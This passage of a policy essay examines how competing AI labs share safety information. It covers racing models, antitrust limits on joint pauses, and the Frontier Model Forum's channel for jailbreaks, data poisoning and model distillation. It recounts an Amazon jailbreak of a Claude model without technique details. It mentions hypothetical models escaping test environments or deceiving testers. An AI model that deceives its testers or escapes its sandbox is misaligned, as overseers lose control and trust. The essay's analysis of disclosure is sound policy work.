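Visibility also supports restraint in the more detailed model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses to protect its own profits without any government telling it to. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

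This is probably the best theoretical support for voluntary restraint. However, the firms count only their own lost profits, and a risk too small to slow them down may still be far larger than the public would accept. The model also has only two firms, and safety improves on a fixed schedule that neither can speed up by sharing research.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached a much less comfortable conclusion about visibility in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have some "enmity" towards each other. With full enmity, a team considers a rival's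 success as bad as a disaster, and with none, it doesn't care who wins.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. In the middle column, enmity is at its maximum and ability ranges from 0 to 2, so ability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution. In the right-hand column, enmity is half as strong and ability ranges from 0 to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Full enmity, skill matters more | Half enmity, skill matters less |
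|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the outcome is safest when no team knows its own ability or its rivals'. When every team knows all the teams' abilities, a leader with a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. In the right-hand column, that openness is still safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows only its own ability takes risks whenever that ability is low.

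The two models disagree mainly because in one of them the race happens only once. A team there that discovers a close rival can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so seeing a rival's progress helps them hold back. Publishing capability results is therefore more likely to reduce risk if labs already have some way to act on them together.

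Neither result is a reason to hide safety methods, because the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model learn how strong their rivals are, not how to build a safer AI. If they instead shared a method that halved the speed they lose by taking precautions, the effect in the formulas would be the same as doubling the range of ability. That reduces the risk whatever the teams know about each other.

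### Warnings that reveal progress

A safety finding can also reveal how advanced a lab is. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model that could find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

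*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves and gives a rival a reason for caution. But the rival may also infer that the lab is ahead, and speed up. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often than other labs, even though dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

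Rewarding labs for reporting dangerous findings can make a rival more likely to respond to a warning by speeding up. With one set of invented values in Ding's formulas, advanced labs publish 10% of their dangerous findings, less advanced labs publish 15%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises the benefit of publishing by half, the publication rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, but the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings. A government that counted only warnings would consider the subsidy a success and miss the change in the rival's response.

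Ding also finds, more reassuringly, that if a lab's only reason for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk even after allowing for the rival's acceleration, because otherwise the lab wouldn't send them. This may not hold if the lab gets a subsidy, or presumably good publicity, for speaking up. The model also covers only one warning and one response, and it assumes that the warning contains no direct information about performance. Anthropic's announcement included benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to infer everything. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

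### The debate over unpublished safety research

Labs have become more secretive about research in general. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the release of ChatGPT changed the incentives, and top AI firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret or, in some cases, to stop publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. According to a summary of that report, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the lab had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

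*On closed-door AI safety research* asks whether labs practise "safety hoarding", keeping important safety work to themselves for commercial reasons. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab wasn't using it. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. This makes it harder to warn other labs when they most need it, before anyone has solved the problem.

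People who have worked at the labs give mixed accounts of how openly they publish safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company published most of its research on existential risk and that the unpublished work was mainly about practical risks. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. One Anthropic staff member described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, though the company did not publish everything.

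Labs also have innocent reasons for not publishing safety work. Writing a good paper takes time, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. The essay suggests that reasons like these probably account for most unpublished safety work. That seems plausible, but whatever the reason, a rival that never hears about a useful safeguard can't benefit from it. The innocent cases should be easier to fix, for example by publishing short research notes instead of full papers.

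The evidence of hoarding is clearer among self-driving car companies. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study, found that employees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their companies. One interviewee, quoted in the essay on closed-door research, called data "the new gold". The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, because a self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe before it can deploy them, and safety knowledge helps it get to market sooner. Frontier labs have had less of this incentive to hoard, but a law that made safety a condition of release could strengthen it. Legislators who want both stricter standards and more sharing may therefore have to require some sharing too.

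Unpublished work can still reach other labs. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and people take know-how with them when they change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki figures reported by Nolan. But informal contacts are unlikely to reach labs in other countries, and labs can't rely on the right person moving in time.

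### Do members-only channels solve the problem?

Defenders of private sharing reply that unpublished research is the wrong measure, because a lab can tell its competitors without telling the world. A members-only channel such as the Frontier Model Forum's removes some of the drawbacks of publishing. Attackers can't read the warning, journalists can't write about it, and the lab's lawyers and press officers may be more willing to approve it. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel to public warnings can make the rival much less likely to speed up after each public warning.

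However, a private channel does little to ease labs' fear of helping competitors when those competitors are members. It works much better for sharing jailbreaks, which other labs can fix quickly and which reveal little about the sender's progress, than for sharing new training methods that would also improve a rival's product. Private sharing might also replace publication, leaving outside researchers to guess what the labs already know and perhaps repeat their work.

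*On closed-door AI safety research* originally urged readers to support the Forum. A commenter objected that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are just publicity, and that a group's existence is little evidence of which kind it is. The author conceded the point, since the full information-sharing agreement isn't public. Members have a similar difficulty judging each other. They can stop helping a free rider only if they can identify it, and a lab that reports nothing may be hiding its findings or may have none.

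## What competition law lets rival labs agree on

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals to restrict competition by agreement, so labs that want to cooperate on safety need legal advice first. If two airlines agree to cancel half their flights, for example, fares rise and passengers have nowhere else to go. Customers would also lose something if two AI labs agreed to hold back their new models for six months, and the labs' good intentions might not protect them in court.

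### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Those benefits include better or cheaper products, but it isn't obvious that they include a lower risk of biological attacks.

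Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so a lab can decide on its own to delay its model for as long as it likes. Felstead notes in the 2025 paper on lab collaboration that courts don't infer a violation merely because rivals watch each other and behave alike. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and state attorneys general, companies and customers can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the damage suffered.

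### Sharing a jailbreak or a test

Labs can probably share jailbreaks without breaking competition law. Stopping a rival's model from helping with ransomware seems unlikely to hurt customers, and Felstead expects courts to uphold most safety collaboration under the rule of reason. The risk comes from commercial information shared along with the warning. If a lab mentions that the flaw also affects a model due out in March, it has told a competitor its release date. Rivals who know each other's release dates and pricing plans can compete less hard without agreeing to do so.

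Access to an unreleased model creates a similar problem, because a competitor may be able to infer its developer's commercial plans from it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators.

Labs that adopt a common test have some statutory protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that research joint ventures and organisations that develop standards will be judged under the rule of reason. If they notify the government, they can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the Act probably covers labs that jointly design methods for attacking their own models, or that exchange benchmarks. But its guarantee for joint ventures applies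 to people making or performing a contract, so an informal understanding between researchers might not qualify. Labs could also face liability if they designed a test that only large companies could afford to pass and then used it to shut out smaller ones.

### Waiting for a pass, or slowing down

If the labs also promise not to release any model until it passes the common test, that promise limits what they sell. The 1993 Act does not cover it, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product.

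Felstead doesn't analyse exactly this promise, but does analyse a stricter scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023. Under that scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other labs stop work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange this:

- **No promises:** each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
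- **A contract between the labs:** a court could well treat this as a limit on output and condemn it per se.
- **A shared auditor:** each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still halts another's work.
- **A legal requirement:** labs that stop because the law orders them to are not violating antitrust law.

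A lab's promise to hold back only its own model if it fails is milder than the second or third arrangement, since labs whose models pass can keep selling. Courts would probably be more likely to judge it under the rule of reason, especially if an independent auditor applied fixed criteria. They have sometimes declined to condemn limits on output automatically when an industry can't work without them. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play each other, but the comparison is weak for AI because labs already sell their models without any such agreement.

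An agreement to slow development in general carries the most legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) identifies the central difficulty: the features that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Labs would need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other and, as the delay game showed, verification and consequences for cheating. Putting these terms in writing would give a plaintiff most of the evidence needed for a case.

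An agreement that escapes the per se rule might still be unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. But bad engineering also endangers people who usually didn't hire the engineer, such as drivers on a badly designed bridge.

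OpenAI's charter shows how easily a promise of restraint can become an agreement. It says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to start assisting, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

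### The cost of a small legal risk

A lab may withhold a warning even when it would probably win in court. In the earlier example of two labs swapping warnings, sending one cost the sender 1 and brought it 2. Suppose that each warning also carries a 1% chance of a successful lawsuit over damage of 50. If the damages are tripled to 150, the expected legal cost is 1.5 and the warning is no longer worth sending. If the lab could limit its liability to the actual damage, the expected legal cost would be 0.5 and it would still send the warning. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why lawyers consider the size of the damages as well as the chance of losing.

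It is unclear how much the fear of antitrust liability limits sharing. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, which suggests that its lawyers were unsure. But the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement under existing law. A lab that wants to keep its findings to itself for commercial reasons may also use antitrust law as an excuse.

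### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in effect from 2000 until December 2024, included "safety zones" in which they presumed a collaboration to be lawful, for example when the companies had a combined market share of 20% or less. The leading labs would probably not have qualified for these zones, so Felstead proposes new guidelines with a zone specifically for AI safety research, or at least a statement that the rule of reason applies.

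Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argued in 2024 that the two goals shouldn't be mutually exclusive and that the antitrust agencies should clarify their position. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and according to Felstead, several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation between labs. However, guidance can't stop private lawsuits, and a new administration can change it.

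A lab can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review". The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a statement that it doesn't intend to sue describes only its present intention. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

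A review letter would suit a specific testing programme much better than a general slowdown, because the lab could describe exactly what it planned to exchange. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The Defense Production Act might protect a wider range of agreements. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September 2026, so he seems unlikely to approve a slowdown.

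### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies that defend computer networks had a similar worry about sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement to reassure them, and a year later Congress went further by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or help in dealing with an attack, as long as they do it for cybersecurity purposes.

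In March 2026, Felstead described this exemption as already in place and saw some merit in the argument that its wording covers some safety research shared between AI labs. A jailbreak that lets someone steal data fits the wording fairly well, but a finding that a model deceives its testers fits much less well because it may involve no attack on a computer system. Felstead therefore recommends either adding AI to the Act or writing a separate exemption. For pauses, the proposal would amend the 1993 research law to allow limits on output that reduce a specific risk, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process.

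### The proposed exemption

Members of both parties have proposed a separate exemption. Representative Latta offered one in the House in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a very similar amendment to the annual defence bill on July 13. Its text appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after an unrelated tribute.

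Both versions would protect companies that exchange information or assistance on serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft of models. They would also protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay or another limit on AI development, if the companies first sent the Attorney General a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. Latta's version would also require a notice to the FTC. Neither version would require the government's approval.

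The protection applies only if companies that receive information use it for safety and have internal controls against other uses. If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of the exchange had another purpose. That could be hard when a safety method also makes a model more useful. Latta's version also withdraws the protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition, so labs would depend on the judgment of whoever held those offices.

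The provisions on delays are looser in some ways than those on sharing. The clause ruling out price-fixing, market division and boycotts refers only to sharing. The wording on delays protects the exchange of information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" but doesn't expressly mention the resulting agreement. The required notice implies that Congress would protect the agreement too, but a cautious lawyer might want the text to say so. Latta's version would also keep the notices secret from the public, which makes sense for details of a vulnerability but is harder to justify for the fact that several companies have agreed to hold back their products.

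*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier that year. The legislation was still a bill, and in mid-September Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026).

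### Who needs an exemption?

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with other labs on safety. He said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and pointed to airlines as an industry in which competitors help each other with safety.

Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. The two companies may not disagree about the law. Lehane's statement is plausible for warnings and common tests, but much less so for a slowdown. Airlines share accident data, but an agreement among them to fly less would be hard to defend legally.

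Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar complaint, saying as a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

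The combination of a pause and regulation makes this worry reasonable. If the three leading labs paused alone, smaller competitors could catch up. But if regulation slowed the smaller ones at the same time, the leaders could keep their positions, spend less on training and go on charging for their existing models. Ferguson had also said in August that competition between model developers looked healthy, citing their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A successful slowdown would presumably mean fewer releases.

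Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions but could still support guidance, as he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024. Opponents of an exemption can still support cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" but proposes a structure for safety talks.

A narrow exemption for sharing warnings seems worth having, since it would remove a possible excuse for not sharing them and carries little risk of a cartel. An exemption for agreements to slow down is riskier, and advance notice to the government is a weak safeguard unless the agreements must also be approved or made public. If Congress instead required labs to stop at a specified level of danger, they wouldn't need to agree with each other, but Felstead thinks such a law is unlikely soon.

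An American exemption also wouldn't bind European authorities. The European Union exempts certain kinds of cooperation, including joint research, and Felstead suggests studying whether those exemptions could protect work on AI safety. The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report to the authorities. These companies don't need a pact with their competitors to take those steps.

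## How information passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for warnings between competing labs is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Its full text isn't public, so outsiders know about it almost entirely from the Forum's announcements, its director's testimony and a few news reports.

### Who belongs and who is in charge

The best count of the Forum's members is six, although sources differ, partly because the Forum's own pages do. One version of its home page shows only the four founders, but its membership page and Meserole's testimony to Congress both list the six companies named earlier. In November the Forum published statements from five members supporting a new project. None came from Meta, but nothing else suggests that Meta has left.

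The six members also run the Forum. According to its *Annual Report* (2025), the board consists of one executive from each company, mostly people who work on policy or governance, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs. Members pay fees and must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, which is very little for companies that spend billions on AI. Nobody on the board represents a government, a university or the public, so if a member stops contributing warnings, the only other board members who could object work for its competitors.

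### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they can exchange:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Besides jailbreaks, they include data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
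- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab might share technical traces that would help others recognise an attacker.
- **Capabilities of concern** are the dangerous abilities described earlier, such as helping with biological weapons, and they include operating autonomously.

The Forum deliberately limited sharing to information about risks that are "unique to frontier AI", mainly those involving weapons and advanced hacking. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is presumably out of scope. Promises to delay a model presumably are too, since the Forum's public descriptions don't mention any.

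Accidents inside a lab are a less obvious gap, because they have no category of their own. If a model escapes its test environment, the lab could share this as evidence of autonomy, which is a capability of concern. But a lab that preferred to keep quiet could argue that none of the three categories applied.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a lab can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model, or to generate synthetic training examples that fix the vulnerability. Presumably it can't use the jailbreak to advertise the rival's weaknesses. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would detect forbidden uses.

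None of the public descriptions mentions a duty to share, a deadline or a penalty for not sharing. The agreement is voluntary and "enables" its signatories to share, so each company apparently decides what to send. A member would probably breach the agreement by leaking another's secrets but not by sending nothing for a year, which would make it legally safer to share too little than too much.

### The route of one jailbreak

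In the earlier example, two labs have a flaw that lets a user get help with a biological weapon by spreading the request over several conversations. Suppose both labs are members of the Forum.

The person who finds the flaw may not work for either lab. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that produce weapons-related answers, but require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that it's unclear whether this agreement lets the finder tell a second lab whose model has the same flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. The second lab may therefore depend on the first to pass on the warning. The labs haven't said whether they share these findings through the Forum.

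The first lab then has to decide how serious the flaw is. In November 2026 the Forum published a common scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) likened the scale to CVSS, the standard for rating flaws in ordinary software.

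The scale should help labs compare findings, but not in this example, because the first version covers only hacking. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21. It hasn't set a score above which a member should warn the others.

If the lab decides to send a warning, the Forum provides legal and technical protection for the exchange, including safeguards for intellectual property and antitrust compliance. It hasn't said who at the sending company must approve the warning or how long approval takes. After finding a flaw, a company could spend three weeks getting its lawyers to agree on the wording without anyone outside knowing.

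The Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks. This is encouraging because a warning sent to the policy department might not be acted on for some time. But it isn't clear whether every member gets every warning or whether senders can choose the recipients. If they can, a lab might warn its business partners and leave out its closest rival.

The second lab now knows about the flaw and is allowed to use the information to fix it. As far as the public can tell, it has no duty to fix the flaw, reply, or tell the sender what it did. The Forum describes no check on whether fixes work, although the sender could often do a rough check by trying the same jailbreak on the second lab's public model a month later.

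### A jailbreak that went to the government

In June 2026 Amazon found a jailbreak in a model made by Anthropic, another member of the Forum. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9 as a general-use version of its powerful Mythos model. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon researchers prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, also a major investor in Anthropic, took the finding to the US government.

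Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the White House put Fable and Mythos under strict export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic brought Fable back on July 1 with a new classifier, an AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

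The parties disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic told officials that it was relatively simple, could be achieved with other models and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

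The agreement clearly covers this kind of jailbreak, but Axios' account doesn't mention the Forum. Amazon may have warned Anthropic through the Forum's channel and got an inadequate response, which would be a failure of adoption. Or Anthropic may have heard about the problem only from the government, which would be a failure of disclosure. A third possibility is that Amazon was testing at the government's request. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that this was unclear, and Amazon said it doesn't share details of such discussions.

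The episode did lead to more cooperation. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and the Forum published its own scale about four months later. Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other affected labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains much more closed, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure. If they are right, a government order did more for open reporting at Anthropic than fifteen months of the voluntary agreement.

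### Sharing, reporting and responding

Amazon's report to the government wasn't an exchange between labs, and nobody has suggested that a law required it. The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes sharing and incident reporting from a third activity, *incident response*, which is the work of containing the damage. If criminals use a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the lab responds by blocking their accounts and repairing the safeguard, perhaps with help from outside lawyers, security contractors or a government agency. It may also have to report the attack to an authority, and it can tell other labs how the jailbreak works so that they can block it too.

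The Forum handles only voluntary sharing. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A law that requires such reports therefore doesn't duplicate the Forum's work and isn't made unnecessary by it.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators, because companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. It suggests that voluntary channels are better for near-misses and other early signs of trouble. It warns that broad definitions of an "incident" would flood regulators with unimportant reports, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to give the cause before they know it.

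Legislators can address most of these sensible concerns while keeping mandatory reports. A law can require a company to report a serious attack whether or not it has told other labs, so that sharing creates no additional duty. It can also ask for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later. The Forum's point about near-misses is stronger, because a company can easily avoid recording a near-miss if the record will draw a regulator's scrutiny.

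### What the Forum says it has achieved

The Forum gave its main account of the results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and "enhanced safety protocols" as well as the jailbreak collections mentioned earlier, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer.

The most specific result concerns *dual-use prompts*, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing the models. This joint work is probably more useful to a lab than another list of jailbreaks.

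The update does not include the number of warnings, response times or any named flaw that a member fixed because of another member's warning. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no figures or examples.

Statements like these are compatible with very different results. Suppose the members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, and each one gave the other five labs something to check, for 200 checks in all. Those checks might lead to 150 repairs, which would make the channel one of the most valuable safety measures in the industry, or to only six, one at each company. The Forum could truthfully report improvements across its member firms in either case.

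The Forum does publish figures for other activities. The same annual report that gives none for information sharing says that a second round of research grants paid more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Grants are easier to count and much less sensitive, but the contrast suggests that the missing figures are probably not an oversight.

Outside tests don't show whether sharing information through the Forum improves its members' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for under $300. All three companies belong to the Forum. Perhaps nobody shared the relevant defences, or Google received them but hadn't used them in that model. Google's safeguards might also have been even weaker without the exchange.

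The Forum plans to let some non-members take part, starting with other frontier AI companies. In February it said it intended to run a pilot, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

### The distillation exchange

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". The Forum calls distillation, the copying method described earlier, adversarial when someone does it covertly or against the developer's rules. The companies were mainly concerned about Chinese competitors.

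The exchange makes practical sense because a copier needs a large number of answers from the stronger model and can move to another lab's model if one lab blocks its accounts. A lab that recognises the pattern can presumably save the others much of the work of detecting it. Exactly what the three companies share is not public.

The copying is a safety problem because the copy lacks the safeguards that make the original refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* had already treated this as a central concern six weeks before Bloomberg's report. Meserole added that if the copier then releases its model openly, criminals of all kinds can use it without worrying about safeguards.

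But the labs also have a strong commercial reason to stop the copying, since it lets a competitor acquire expensive abilities cheaply. The usual line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is commercial. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April that people largely consider the practice legitimate if the researchers aren't trying to build models that compete with the company's own. A test based mainly on safety would treat a dangerous model that nobody sells as a greater concern than a harmless competing one.

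Just Security gives two separate reasons for government action. The first is to protect American companies from industrial-scale theft. The second is to keep advanced abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which would matter even if the companies lost no money.

Labs have both commercial and safety reasons to warn each other about copiers, which changes the incentives described earlier. A lab that warns a rival about a jailbreak gains a somewhat lower chance of a scandal or disaster that would hurt both. Warning a rival about a copier also helps to hold back a company that competes with them both, a benefit the lab can expect even if no disaster ever happens.

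The labs started sharing this information even though their forum's director, Meserole, considered the legal position unclear. In June, two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and noted that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable". The uncertainty may have limited what the labs shared, but since they shared anyway, similar uncertainty is a less convincing reason for a lab not to share a safety warning.

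The case is good evidence that fierce competitors can use the Forum to exchange information about a current threat. The agreement probably helped, because the companies' lawyers had already approved a way to exchange sensitive material. The case is much weaker evidence that companies would share a finding that hurt their own interests, such as the discovery that a model already on sale can help to make a weapon. Such a finding would be a better test of the channel, but the public record contains no example of a member sharing one.

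Cooperation among labs may not be enough even when their interests align. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient" and argues for government help, partly because Chinese companies keep trying to copy American models that could have military uses.

### Reasons for secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that the value of sharing falls quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing their competitive position. Many of the warnings would also be dangerous to publish. Meserole has a related worry about information that companies volunteer to the government, and asked Congress to clarify when officials might have to disclose it.

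These are good reasons to keep the warnings secret, but weaker reasons to keep the totals secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the labs to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks and notify all the affected labs at once. It would publish how common and how severe the jailbreaks were, and how long each model's developer took to fix them. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws between companies since 1988.

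A defender of the Forum could reply that totals are easy to misread. A lab could send fifty trivial jailbreaks to look generous, whereas Meserole wants "signal rather than volume." If the figures were broken down by company, the lab with the best testers might report the most flaws and look the least safe. Even without names, readers might guess whose flaws they were, because the Forum has only six members.

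Figures for the whole group, broken down by severity, would avoid most of these problems. The Forum's new rating scale should make them easier to produce, at least for hacking. In March 2025 the Forum proposed a similar compromise for the results of biological safety tests, with some made public, some shared with trusted experts and some kept inside the company. The exchange could likewise publish the number of warnings and the typical repair time while keeping the jailbreaks private. An outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could read a sample of the warnings and find out what the recipients did about them.

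## What labs learn by testing each other's models and doing research together

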